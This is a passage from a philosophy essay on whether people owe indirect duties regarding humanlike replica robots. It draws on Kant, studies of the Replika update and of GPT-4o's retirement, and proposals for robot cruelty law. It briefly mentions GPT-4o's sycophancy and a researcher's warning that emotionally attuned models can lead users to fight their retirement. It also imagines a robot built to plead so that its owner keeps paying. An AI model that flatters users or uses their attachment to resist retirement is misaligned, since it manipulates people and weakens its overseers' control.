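The specialists told Carpenter that none of this affected their decisions about sending a robot into danger. Carpenter still worries that operators might hesitate if robots became more lifelike. Her evidence is self-reported, and several of the specialists described putting emotion aside as part of the job. But their answers make sense, because a soldier can be fond of a robot and still want it to take the blast instead of a friend. Attachment therefore doesn't always give others a reason to preserve the robot.

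Their experience also illustrates Coeckelbergh's condition about working with robots. When the team lost a robot, a person was more likely to have to approach the next bomb. Someone who sabotaged the robot would have wronged the whole team, including members who felt no affection for it.

### The Replika update

Better evidence about losing a companion comes from Replika, an app that provides AI friends and partners. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority took action against the app's developer over reports that children could reach sexual content. The developer responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had flirted with their users now told them to change the subject.

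*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update. Posting increased overall, so the proportions are more informative. Negative posts went from about 25% of the total to 38%, and posts that mentioned mental health problems went from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. In 40 of these, the writers linked their sadness to having lost their Replika altogether.

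People who post on a fan forum are not typical users, and De Freitas and colleagues accept that their comparison can't establish causation. But they found no similar rise in negative posts at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different update in June 2023. The share of negative posts also stayed high on almost every day until the data ended, nearly four weeks later. Sweeney's comparison with films was about the distress of seeing a robot damaged, and these findings count against extending it to the loss of a companion.

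De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed and to rate how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. In another survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. Replika's chief executive helped post the mourning survey on official channels, and the other survey went to fan forums, so both probably overrepresent devoted users.

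A company may be able to reduce users' grief over a changed companion, though not eliminate it, by letting them return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine either that an update had made their companion cold towards them or that it had changed nothing. Among those who imagined a cold companion, mourning averaged 51 points if they could not go back and 39 if the company let them return to the old version. Among those who imagined an update that changed nothing and could not be reversed, it averaged 8.

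### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Most Replika companions are not copies of real people, so Li and Lan's interviews are closer to the case of Anna. Li and Lan spoke to 26 people in China who had talked to a chatbot for at least a month as if it were someone who had died, usually a parent or grandparent. One woman compared hers to a crutch that could hold her up for a moment. Another had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She felt forgiven after talking to the chatbot, though she knew it wasn't real.

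So a replica can comfort people who know it is a replica, and someone who destroys it could deprive them of that comfort. The interviews don't show how badly people would take such a loss. Li and Lan also chose people who had kept using such a chatbot for a month, so they probably missed those who had tried one once and found it horrible.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts under the protest's hashtag over nine days that month. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user insisted that a companion called Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. Another wished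 for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the protests up to the end of March and classified them with an AI model. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of any replacement (a post could give two reasons).

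These figures suggest that grief was only part of the protest, since many people objected to losing a tool or a choice. The protesters were also unusually committed. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection published almost ten posts each on average. Even if only one user in a thousand is harmed, that harm still counts, though its rarity matters when a company weighs the cost of preventing it.

At least one company has accepted users' feelings about a model as a reason to act. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* listed the loss to users who value specific models as one of four drawbacks of retiring them. The document doesn't use the word "attachment", and the users it describes include people who find a model useful as well as people who are fond of it. Anthropic's help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* is closer to describing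 attachment, since it refers to users who value a model's character "on a personal level".

Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents a permanent loss but doesn't help someone who misses the model now. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says this was partly because many users loved the model, though the company doesn't promise to do the same for other models. Anthropic also cites the possible welfare of the models themselves, so the commitments are only partly an example of indirect duties.

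### The widower wants to delete the robot

Suppose the widower finds he can't get over Anna's death while the robot asks him every evening, in her voice, how his day was. He wants to delete the robot, but his son begs him not to.

Owning the robot doesn't excuse the widower, just as owning the recipe cards didn't excuse the brother. The son's attachment doesn't settle the matter either, because his father can be hurt too. The widower should first look for a way to spare them both. The son could take the robot with him when he moves out. Or his father could switch it off and keep its memory in case one of them feels differently in five years, much as Anthropic keeps its retired models. If the father deletes it only because that is quicker, he treats his son much as the brother treated his sister.

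Sometimes no such compromise is possible, for example if the son is nine and will be at home for another decade. If the widower finds living with the robot unbearable, he may get rid of it, because the boy's attachment can't oblige him to share a house indefinitely with a copy of his dead wife. But he should warn his son and give him time to say goodbye. He also owes his son more than he would owe a neighbour who had grown fond of hearing the robot through the wall, because he brought it home and let it read to the boy at bedtime, and so is partly responsible for the boy's attachment.

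Anna's own wishes could change the answer if she had said before she died that she never wanted anyone to copy her. If the dead can be wronged, keeping the robot may insult her even if everyone treats it gently. Her son's comfort would then depend on using her likeness in a way she had refused, which seems a good reason to give his attachment less weight. His grief would be no smaller, so he would still have a claim to have his time with the robot ended gently.

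### When the attachment does harm

The son might start turning down invitations from friends so he can spend every evening with the robot. The duty to respect his attachment is for his sake, so it can't require his father to preserve something that is ruining his life.

Some people who spoke to Li and Lan worried about becoming dependent. One man was afraid to treat a chatbot as his dead friend because he might get hurt again. Li and Lan also found that users tended to idealise the dead person, and that memories of conversations with the chatbot could blur into memories of the person. If the robot had this effect on Anna's son, he might gradually lose some of his memories of his mother.

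Critics raised similar worries about GPT-4o. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), one version drew criticism for being so agreeable that it bordered on sycophancy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that users' attachment is itself a safety problem, because a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to fight its retirement.

If attachment to a model harms people, that may be a good reason to retire it. But losing the model can also hurt them, which is a reason to retire it gradually. Similarly, someone who depends on sleeping pills may be better off without them and still suffer if a doctor stops the prescription overnight.

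It also matters who decides that an attachment is harmful. The widower wants the robot gone for his own reasons, and a company saves money when it retires a model, so both have a motive to call other people's affection unhealthy. The widower should look at how his son is doing, for example whether he sleeps and sees his friends. If the son is an adult who understands the risks, his father should be even more reluctant to overrule him for his own good.

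Companies can also create attachments on purpose. A manufacturer might make a robot plead in Anna's voice whenever the widower tries to cancel his subscription. His son's distress would be just as real, so the widower would still have to take it into account. But the manufacturer would have wronged them both by using the son's love to keep the father paying, and it should pay for the help they need to stop using the robot.

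### When a company controls the replica

Now suppose that the robot's voice and memory run on the manufacturer's computers. The manufacturer wants to close the service, but the father and son both want to keep it. The company sold them a copy of Anna expecting them to come to love it. Lai argues that companies that cultivate companion-like characters take on long-term obligations and can't treat withdrawing one as a purely technical matter.

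A company can't reasonably be expected to keep every replica running forever. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. But Lai suggests several cheaper measures, such as archives, optional access to old versions and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. The Anna robot's manufacturer could let the family download the robot's memory and voice so that another firm could run them.

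A substitute may not satisfy people who are attached to something in particular. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers can still use the retired models. According to Wu, however, OpenAI withdrew the later version of GPT-4o from developers too, four days after removing the model from ChatGPT. Wu adds that the most recent fixed version still available to developers dates from November 2024. Someone who had spent 2025 talking to the later version could not get it back.

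Even improving a replica can hurt people who are attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 302 users to three groups. One group imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. On average they agreed that this was a technical advance, but their mourning averaged 40 points. The average was 21 in the group whose imagined companion had simply become better at understanding them, and 14 in the group that imagined no change. If a manufacturer made the Anna robot wittier and better informed, the son might likewise feel that his mother's voice now belonged to a stranger.

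People attached to a model can be hurt by how a company retires it as well as by losing it. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, which at least let people say goodbye. Wu reports that OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5 the previous summer. Replacing the model didn't require this, and people about to lose a companion could reasonably have felt mocked.

### How far attachment limits an owner

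A woman owns a garden with an old tree that her neighbour has looked at from his kitchen for forty years. If she wants to fell it to let light into her house, his fondness for it is a reason to talk to him first, and perhaps to prune it instead, but it doesn't give him a veto. If she would fell it only to spite him, his fondness is enough to make felling it wrong.

The strength of an attached person's claim on a replica's owner seems to depend on how much the person stands to lose and how much the owner would have to give up. Suppose a widower owns a replica robot that his son is attached to. He should stop beating it where his son can hear, because this distresses his son and he loses nothing worth having by stopping. He should also keep the robot charged while his son is on holiday, since that takes little effort. But twenty years of repairs would cost him a great deal, so his son can't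 demand that he pay for them, though the son might offer to pay himself.

The son also can't control everything about the robot merely because changes upset him. Suppose he moves abroad and asks his widowed father never to alter its voice, teach it a new recipe or let visitors talk to it. The father may reasonably refuse, because he has to live with the robot and his son doesn't. But if the father decides to sell it, he should first ask his son whether he wants it.

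## What these duties protect the replica from, and where they fail

Kant's duty to oneself, carry-over, expressed vice and attachment all give people reasons to leave a replica alone, but they apply in different circumstances. Six cases show the differences. In each, the replica looks and pleads like a human being but feels nothing.

1. A man burns a replica with a blowtorch in a town square because he enjoys its screams.
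2. Another man does the same in a locked cellar. Nobody will ever find out, and his character is so settled that nothing he does there will change it.
3. The last human being alive smashes a replica with a brick.
4. The widower calmly deletes the Anna robot, which his son loves.
5. A clerk at a storage company deletes a replica that nobody loves.
6. Engineers repeatedly close a lift door on a replica to check that the door would not crush a passenger.

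The table shows whether each ground gives someone a reason not to do these things.

| Case | Duty to oneself | Carry-over | Expressed vice | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public torture for fun | Yes, if it dulls his sympathy | Yes, if cruelty spreads to people | Yes | Yes, if anyone cares about the replica or the person it depicts |
| Secret torture, fixed character | No, unless the act is demeaning in itself | No | Yes, if he enjoys the idea of suffering | Only if it insults the person it depicts |
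| Last person smashes a replica | Very weak | No | Only if she does it out of cruelty | No, unless she can wrong the dead |
| Calm deletion of a loved replica | Perhaps, out of gratitude | Hardly | No | Yes, but the owner's needs can outweigh it |
| Deletion of a replica nobody loves | No | No | No | No |
| Damage in a safety test | No, if no gentler method would do | Slightly, if it hardens the engineers | No | Only if someone loves that replica |

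### The square and the cellar

The man in the square has several reasons to stop. He enjoys the idea of someone's agony, he may be blunting his own sympathy, and a child in the crowd may copy him. Anyone who loves the replica will be horrified. Some of these reasons depend on uncertain psychological claims, but he should stop if even one of the reasons is good.

Critics of Kant have used cases like the cellar to argue about animals. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (Fieldhouse, 2004) describes Christina Hoff's example of a man who is kind to everyone he knows but secretly burns stray dogs to death. It also reports James Skidmore's claim that brutal treatment of animals would be objectionable even if it had no effect on how the person thinks of or treats human beings. Many people find this obvious, but anyone who thinks all duties regarding animals are indirect has to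 deny it, at least if those duties rest on such effects.

Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, discusses a man who tortures kittens for amusement. He has trained himself to see harm to animals as morally irrelevant, and the torture makes him no more likely to mistreat people. Svoboda thinks he still has a reason to stop, because anyone who knowingly causes an organism unnecessary harm erodes their own virtue. This argument doesn't protect the replica in the cellar, because the replica is not an organism, nothing can go badly for it, and its torturer's character will not change. Kant's later argument also fails here, because it depends on cruelty dulling a feeling, which would be a change in the torturer's character.

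That leaves expressed vice, the idea that an act is wrong because it reveals a flaw the person already has. The philosopher Peter Carruthers used this idea to explain why cruelty to animals is wrong. He thought it reveals an indifference to suffering. Fieldhouse objects that a symptom of a flaw is not itself a wrong. She imagines a mother who suspects from her son's clothes that he has become involved with drugs. The mother has reason to worry, but forbidding the clothes would be misguided unless they were causing the drug use.

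The comparison is a good reply to someone who treats cruelty only as evidence. The boy's clothes are evidence of what he does elsewhere, but the man in the cellar is enjoying the thought of a person's agony as he burns the replica. If Sparrow is right that such enjoyment is part of what cruelty is, setting the vice aside does not leave the man an innocent activity to continue. But this objection is only to his enjoyment, so someone who burned the replica out of curiosity about how silicone melts would have done nothing wrong by this standard.

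### The last person alive

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on earth destroying every living thing he could, and argued that he would be doing wrong even though no other people were left to harm. Suppose instead that the last woman on earth destroys only a replica. She destroys much less than Routley's last man, and doing so can't make her more dangerous to other people, because there are none.

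The last woman still exists, so Kant's duty to oneself could still apply to her. But Camenzind notes that, for Kant, shared feeling has no moral value in itself and is useful only for treating other people well. A Kantian could say that she should stay fit for human company out of respect for the humanity in her own person, but it is hard to see why when she knows she will never have company again.

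Whether she does wrong then depends on why she picks up the brick. If she wants to hear something break, she does nothing wrong. If she first makes the replica kneel and beg because she misses having power over people, she shows the same vice as the man in the cellar. Smashing it would also be foolish if she later regretted losing the only voice that answered her.

### Deletion and useful damage

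If the widower deletes the Anna robot without cruelty, the main reason against it is his son's claim, which may require him to wait, ask his son or offer him the robot. Kant's remarks about old dogs might add another reason, gratitude for the robot's service. Neither reason applies in the clerk's case, because nobody will miss the replica and it never served him.

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, thinks this kind of dependence on other people discredits Kant's view of animals. On that view, pulling the head off a kitten is no worse in itself than doing the same to a teddy bear. Apart from any effect on the habits of the person doing it, each act is wrong only if someone cares about the kitten or the bear. Sebo points out that an object can therefore gain or lose moral protection without changing.

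Suppose an old man who loves his replica dies without family or friends. The clerk is then permitted to wipe it. Saying the same about his cat would be appalling, but it is much easier to accept about a replica, which resembles a box of letters that nobody alive remembers writing or receiving. The dependence that Sebo describes is a serious fault in a theory of duties about cats, but it may be the correct result for things that feel nothing.

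The engineers can also defend themselves, since they are not cruel, have a good purpose, and can use a replica that nobody owns or knows. Carry-over still gives them some reason to treat the replica with care if it screams every time the door closes. Fieldhouse presents a dilemma about researchers who make animals ill to cure people. If a researcher learns to feel no sympathy for the animals, then hurting animals need not make anyone callous towards people. If he keeps his sympathy and overrides it daily, he damages his sympathy for people, and the theory implies that his research is wrong.

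This leaves out the possibility that the damage to the researcher's sympathy is real but small, and that a cure for a disease is worth it. The engineers' position is even easier, because they can switch off the voice or take turns at the controls.

### If cruelty made people kinder

Allen Wood objects to Kant by imagining the reverse of the psychological facts Kant relied on. He imagines, in a passage Timmermann quotes, that by "a quirk of human psychology" torturing animals made people kinder to one another, perhaps by letting them vent their aggression. Kant's argument would then apparently make it a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Wood thinks no acceptable account of cruelty could have this result, whatever the psychological facts.

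Companies could sell replicas for people to beat as an outlet for violence. A trial might find that violent men who battered a begging replica for an hour a week hit their partners a third less often. Someone who opposed beating replicas only because the violence might carry over to people would then have to recommend the sessions. The evidence on catharsis makes such a result unlikely, but Wood's objection depends only on its being possible.

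The recommendation is monstrous in the case of puppies because they suffer, but nobody suffers in the sessions with replicas, and some women escape a beating. The reversal is therefore much less embarrassing for someone who defends only carry-over than it is for Kant, and it may even seem humane.

A Kantian who appeals to the duty to oneself has a partial reply, because that duty leaves people some choice about how to strengthen their sympathy. Kant recommended visiting sickrooms and debtors' prisons, and a man who could become gentler that way would have no duty to beat a replica. The reply fails if beating a replica is the only way for him to repair his moral capacities. Timmermann says that indirect duties bring an element of consequentialism into Kant's ethics, because people would have no duty regarding animals if neglecting it did their moral capacities no harm. By the same reasoning,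 the man would have a duty to beat the replica.

The Kantian could instead say that the sessions are demeaning regardless of their effects. But because the effect on the man is good in this case, the Kantian would have to rely on Sparrow's point about taking pleasure in the thought of torment.

A virtue ethicist can judge such pleasure without waiting for the trial. As with Cappuccio and colleagues' supervised programme, the judgement depends on why a man attends, so two men who strike the same blows can be judged differently. A defender of carry-over cannot distinguish between them if their blows have the same effects.

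However, the sessions might work only for men who enjoy them. The virtue ethicist would then have to tell a man to give up his one reliable way of not hitting his wife, for the sake of his own character. The virtue ethicist better explains what is bad about him, but this advice seems wrong, because his wife's safety matters more than whether he spends an hour a week badly. He should go to the sessions and also try to become someone who doesn't need them.

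In this decision, the wife's safety and the husband's character are reasons for different choices. Nothing about the replica itself, including its begging, counts as a reason for either.

### Limits without weighing

Kant's limits on agonising animal experiments have the same structure. On Camenzind's reading, Kant accepts an experiment only if it brings an important benefit and the experimenter keeps the harm to the animals as low as possible. A utilitarian would agree with both conditions but would also require the benefit to be large enough to justify the remaining harm, which Kant's account does not.

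Suppose an experiment would make a useful vaccine slightly cheaper but would require keeping a thousand dogs in agony for a month. A utilitarian can refuse because this is too much agony for too little benefit. On Kant's conditions, if the benefit counts as important and no gentler method exists, the agony matters only through its effect on the experimenters.

Matthew Altman has defended Kant by saying that human interests do not automatically override those of animals. Camenzind calls this misleading because animals' interests do not count morally on Kant's view, so they cannot be weighed against human interests at all. Camenzind has argued elsewhere that the duty to oneself rules out agonising experiments even when they serve a morally required purpose. On that reading, the duty would protect the dogs much better, but their pain would still not count morally.

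Even Svoboda's more demanding theory doesn't clearly include this step. He counts harm as unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or if some reasonable, less harmful means would achieve it. Neither condition compares the amount of harm with the size of the benefit. He also argues that indirect duties are not easily overridden, because the duty to improve one's own character is as important as any other. This may make the duty strict, but even a strict duty can give the animal's own good no independent weight.

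An indirect duty can therefore limit how people treat a thing even if what happens to the thing itself carries no weight. The lift engineers might have to turn off the replica's voice, stop once they have enough data, and keep visitors away. With the voice off, closing the door a thousand times is no worse than closing it once, apart from the wear on the equipment. If the replica says it is frightened of the dark, the engineers have no reason to leave a light on overnight for its sake.

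Some writers on robots find this unsatisfactory. Flattery cites Coeckelbergh's earlier suspicion that the reasons for moral consideration should come at least partly from the well-being or status of the recipient, and Gunkel's complaint that arguments like Darling's use robots as means to human ends. Flattery replies that these arguments assume robots are not sentient and have no moral standing, so there is nobody to use in a morally bad sense. The reply is fair as long as that assumption is true. Kant's theory leaves out the interests of the dogs in the vaccine experiment, but a replica only appears to have interests. If a replica turned out to feel something, the engineers' rules would share the fault in Kant's theory, because they would leave out the replica's interests.

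### Permission, apology and moving the danger

De Kenessey's test of who can release a person from a duty needs care here. If the owner of Regan's dog told the neighbour she didn't mind the kicking, he would no longer wrong her, but he would still wrong the dog. It is therefore useful to ask whether any duty remains after every human with a claim has given it up.

Timmermann compares Kant's view of animals to looking after someone else's child, where you owe the parent a duty that involves the child. He admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because a child can become a person to whom others owe duties directly. If the parents told a babysitter she need not feed the baby, she would still have to feed it. The borrowed book in Broadie and Pybus's example is like the friend's watercolour, because the borrower may burn it once the lender no longer wants it. Once the son, Anna's sister and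 everyone else no longer object, the Anna robot is like the book, except for whatever the widower owes himself.

The widower can't simply excuse himself from this duty to himself. Kant saw that such a duty looks contradictory, because the person bound by it could always release himself, and he answered that people have no authority to dispose of the humanity in their own person. Whether or not Kant was right, the robot has no say. If the manufacturer programmed it to tell the widower, in Anna's voice, that she doesn't mind being hit, he would have no more right to hit it than before, and he might find it easier to start. The robot's inability to give valid permission doesn't prove that nobody owes it anything, since babies can't give permission either, but a baby still has a claim when its parents' claims are gone.

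Apologies for mistreating the robot are also owed to people. If the widower beats it, he owes his son an apology for frightening him, and he may owe Anna's sister one for the insult. Saying sorry to the robot could help him change, but even if it replied that it forgave him, he would still owe his son an apology. If he has broken its arm, he should ask his son whether he wants it mended. If his son would rather spend the money on a weekend away together, nobody has grounds to complain that the arm stays broken, whereas a dog with a broken leg needs a vet whatever its owner prefers.

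Carry-over makes it harder to say whom the widower should apologize to. If he beats the robot for years and then hits a new partner, he owes her an apology for hitting her. If he never hits anyone, no particular person can complain that he raised the risk of violence, though people who lived with him might resent it. A breach of a duty to himself seems to call for remorse and reform, but it is unclear what it would mean for him to compensate himself.

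The last test is whether people could satisfy the duty by removing the danger in some other way. Kant thinks people are mistaken to see animal suffering as morally like human suffering, and Fieldhouse asks why he then tells them to avoid cruelty to animals. If the mistake is what makes cruelty dangerous, they could train themselves not to make it. Fieldhouse calls Kant's approach damage control. She reports a similar argument by Skidmore, that people can shape their sympathies to fit their moral beliefs. His example is abortion, where some people feel acute sympathy for an embryo and others see tissue of no importance.

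If a clinic could remove a person's reaction to replicas without affecting their sympathy for human beings, the widower could beat the robot all night without becoming more dangerous to his son. Neither carry-over nor a duty to protect his sympathy would then give him a reason to stop. By contrast, making a man unable to notice his dog's pain would not mean he had treated the dog rightly.

No such clinic exists, and Cappuccio and colleagues warned that people use the same social abilities with robots and humans, so training away the response to one might damage the response to the other. Until someone can reliably separate the two responses, leaving the robot alone may be the only safe way for the widower to protect his sympathy. Fieldhouse mentions that bullfighting doesn't seem to have made Spaniards more brutal to each other than people elsewhere, but this is weak evidence because countries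 differ in many ways and most Spaniards are not bullfighters. The imagined treatment still shows that the duty is about the widower's reactions and that the robot's safety is a side effect.

When a duty depends on someone's attachment to the replica, it matters how the attachment ends. The widower's duty to his son would end if the son naturally fell out of love with the robot. But the widower could not meet that duty by secretly putting something in his son's tea to stop him loving it. The son has a claim to decide for himself what he loves, and interfering with that would be a worse wrong than smashing the robot. When the objection is to the vice a person expresses, it lasts as long as the vice does. Muting the robot would not make the man in the cellar any less cruel if he went on imagining the screams. Treatment that stopped him from enjoying the idea of suffering would remove the fault,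 and with it the objection to what he does to the replica.

### Habits that protect nobody

These duties are useful only if people keep them, and people may find it hard to stay gentle with a replica if they believe gentleness does it no good. Schopenhauer complained in 1840 that Kant's theory turned compassion for animals into mere practice for compassion towards human beings. People who see gentleness towards a replica as practice may tire of it, particularly if they think they have practised enough.

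Svoboda answers a related objection, that it is selfish to treat animals well for the sake of one's own virtue. He says benevolence requires sincere concern for another creature's well-being. Someone who tends an injured bird while thinking only of their own virtue will therefore not become benevolent, just as nobody becomes a good friend by thinking only about how good a friend they are becoming.

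This answer is good for birds but creates a problem for replicas. A person who knows that the Anna robot has no well-being can't be sincerely concerned for the robot. They could pretend to be, come to half believe that it feels something, or be gentle for a reason unrelated to its well-being. A habit based on pretence or half belief may not last once the person is clearly reminded of the facts.

*Kant and Moral Responsibility for Animals* defends Kant by separating what an attitude seems to be about from what justifies it. It argues that Kant can explain why our moral attitudes seem to be about the animals themselves, even though they don't come from attributing rights to animals. If this is right, someone could respond directly to the robot's face, without thinking about their own character, and still accept on reflection that the reasons for being gentle don't come from the robot.

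People can respond like this for a short time. Flattery describes workshops in which Darling let groups play with Pleo dinosaur robots for about 45 minutes and then told them to destroy the robots. Every participant refused, although they believed that the robots felt nothing. But they had only just met the robots, were in company, and had nothing to lose by refusing. A man who has lived with a replica for ten years, and is woken by it every night with the same complaint, would find it harder to keep responding with sympathy. Skidmore's point about abortion suggests that people's sympathy can shift to match their beliefs, so his may fade because he believes the replica has no mind.

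Many gun owners similarly treat every gun as loaded, including one they have just emptied, and never point it at anyone, though they know this usually protects nobody. The habit lasts because instructors drill it, other shooters object when someone breaks it, and they have heard of guns that turned out to be loaded. A rule against hurting anything that looks human could work the same way if people sometimes mistook human beings for replicas. Where such mistakes are impossible, as in the widower's kitchen, the rule has to rely on training and other people's disapproval.

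A duty based on character also gives the replica little protection from people who are confident in their own. If the official reason for being gentle is that cruelty corrupts, anyone who thinks he is incorruptible will make an exception for himself, and some of these people will be wrong. Parents could avoid the problem by telling their children that the robot really feels pain, but the children would eventually learn the truth and might then conclude that the rule applied only to children.

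### How rare the failures are

A defender of indirect duties can reply that most of these failures occur only in cases philosophers have invented. No real person can be certain that his character will never change. Secret abuse can be discovered, especially when a household robot may record what happens to it. A replica of a particular person usually exists because somebody loved or admired that person. The defender concludes that real people will nearly always have some reason not to torture a replica. Timmermann quotes Wood's objection but similarly concedes to Kant that, as human beings happen to be, those who mistreat animals do seem more likely to treat people badly.

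Research on public reactions gives the defender some support. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* found that people argued about property and sentience when the robot was less lifelike, and more about the abuser's character when it was more humanlike. Someone who tortures a convincing replica in front of others can therefore expect them to think worse of him, whether or not they think the replica matters.

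Indirect duties can also apply to people who don't harm the replica themselves. According to *Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, some Kantians believe that Kant's position condemns factory farming. Fieldhouse explains Dan Egonsson's argument for vegetarianism, which is that people who eat meat from intensive farms accept cruelty they never see, and accepting cruelty may harden them as practising it does. If so, a person who pays to watch videos of replicas screaming may have the same reason to stop as the person who makes them. The duty would then apply in more cases, but it would rely on an even less tested claim about psychology.

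The defender is largely right about the last woman and the man of fixed character. A real man in a cellar should not risk other people's safety on his own opinion that nothing can make him worse. But the reply is less convincing about being observed, because if people keep lifelike robots at home, as the widower does, most abuse will happen where few others can see it. The reply also depends on the claim that real people can be corrupted by how they treat replicas. This is the carry-over claim itself, and the evidence for it is thin.

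The protections may also fail together. Imagine a million homes with replicas. In nine homes out of ten, somebody would notice abuse; in nine out of ten, somebody loves the replica; and in nine out of ten, the owner still feels enough sympathy to hold back. If these protections were independent, all three would be missing in 1,000 homes. But a man who lives alone, has no visitors and cares for nobody is likely to lack all three. If they were always missing in the same homes, 100,000 homes would have none of them. These figures are invented, but they show that a defender can't infer that failures are rare because each protection usually holds.

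Calm deletion will be common, because companies will scrap returned robots and replicas will outlive the people who loved them. Defenders of these duties therefore should not claim that someone nearly always has a reason to object. They should instead argue that deleting an unloved replica is not a failure of protection, since it deprives the replica of nothing and hurts nobody else. That is a good answer if the replica feels nothing. But it also means that the protection ends where a being with moral standing would need it most, when no one is watching, no one's character will suffer, and no one cares.

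## Whether protection without standing can take the form of rights, law or design rules

A legislature could try to close some of these gaps by giving replicas rights. A legal right would bind even an owner who feels no sympathy for his replica and lives with nobody who loves it. But whether something that feels nothing can have a right depends on what a right is.

### What counts as a right

Flattery uses the word "right" for any protection or assurance that a society or community gives a being, whether by statute or by an informal rule that people enforce. His examples include a tenant's use of a parking space and an academic's entitlement to wear doctoral robes at a ceremony. In this sense, a law against beating replicas would give every replica a right, even if the legislators cared only about human beings. But then a historic house that its owner may not demolish would seem to have a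 right too, which sounds odd.

Philosophers usually mean something stricter by a right. On Joseph Raz's account, someone has a right only if some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. The Anna robot has no well-being, so it can't have rights of this kind. H. L. A. Hart tied rights to control over another person's duty. Suppose a man promises his friend that he will look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but Hart thought the friend holds the right, because the friend can insist on the promise or release the man from it. The Anna robot has no such control, because it can't release anyone from a duty by saying "I don't mind."

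Hart's test also excludes babies and dogs, and he thought it misused the word to speak of their rights. So failing his test doesn't show that a being doesn't matter. Failing Raz's test for lack of any well-being is more serious, because no duty could then protect the being for its own sake.

A court could fine the widower for using his poker whichever theory is right, but the choice of theory matters more when the protection ends. Suppose a country bans beating replicas. Twenty years later, researchers show that beating them never made anyone more violent, the public no longer minds it, and Parliament repeals the ban. In Flattery's sense, replicas have lost a right, but nobody has wronged them. If Parliament repealed the law against beating dogs, the dogs would have a grievance whatever researchers had found about the effects on people.

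The law can give rights to things that feel nothing. A company can own land and sue, and Cappuccio and colleagues note that the legal concept of personal rights has expanded to include parts of ecosystems. A court could appoint a guardian for the Anna robot and order the widower to pay £5,000 into an account in its name. But it is unclear how the guardian should spend it. A company's directors can consider what would serve its shareholders, but the robot's guardian could only consider what the son wants or what Anna would have wanted.

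Cappuccio and colleagues think robots deserve moral consideration but not rights, which in their view imply a special status and dignity. They borrow Sparrow's test of whether people would ever put preserving a robot ahead of the rights of a human being, and they think no robot could pass it in our society. But the test is too strict, because most people would not put a dog ahead of a human being either, and many of them still believe dogs have rights.

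### Rights for our sake

Several critics say that rights based on indirect duties are not real rights. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel complain that indirect-duty arguments are based only on human interests. John-Stewart Gordon, whom Flattery quotes, sees a "great weakness" in the argument because the robot itself has no moral claim under it.

Flattery replies to all three that they reject the argument's starting assumptions about sentience and standing. Anyone may dispute those assumptions, as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel do. But someone who accepts them can't object that the robot has no claim, because that follows directly from the assumptions.

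This is a good defence of the argument, but it doesn't show that the conclusion should be about "rights". If Gordon means only that a protection without a claim behind it is not a moral right, Flattery could agree and call it a protection. That might be wiser anyway, because people who hear that replicas have rights may infer that someone has discovered feelings in them. The son, who already finds it hard to remember that his robot is a machine, would find it even harder.

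### Cruelty law and property law

In the best-known legal proposal, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asks whether people's tendency to project feelings onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, modelled on animal abuse laws. In a magazine article from the same year, reproduced in ISPR's *Extending legal protection to social robots* (2012), she says she thinks the law may one day be justified in treating social robots differently from toasters because their makers design them to engage people socially, though she admits that the idea seems far-fetched.

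Property law already protects robots from strangers. If a neighbour smashes the Anna robot, he has damaged the widower's property. Flattery points out that a law like Darling's would have a different purpose, which is to stop people from becoming worse towards each other, and would also bind owners. Property law lets you smash the windows of your own car, but a cruelty law would forbid you to beat your own robot, just as you may not beat your own dog.

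Legislators usually protect animals because animals can suffer. Flattery replies that strict Kantians, who thought animals had no moral standing, could have passed the same laws for the sake of human beings. He is right that a law's wording need not show why it was passed. But the reason affects how courts apply the law in doubtful cases. A judge who thinks the law exists to prevent suffering will ask how much the dog suffered, while a judge applying a robot law would have to ask how cruel the act looked or how the act was likely to affect the owner.

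A cruelty law would also fail to prevent much of the harm to attached people. Animal law in many countries lets a farmer kill a cow for meat but not torment it. A similar robot law would forbid the widower to beat the robot but let him sell it for scrap, which would hurt his son more. To help the son, the law would have to give him something different, such as notice of the sale or the first chance to buy the robot.

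### A ban that stops at the front door

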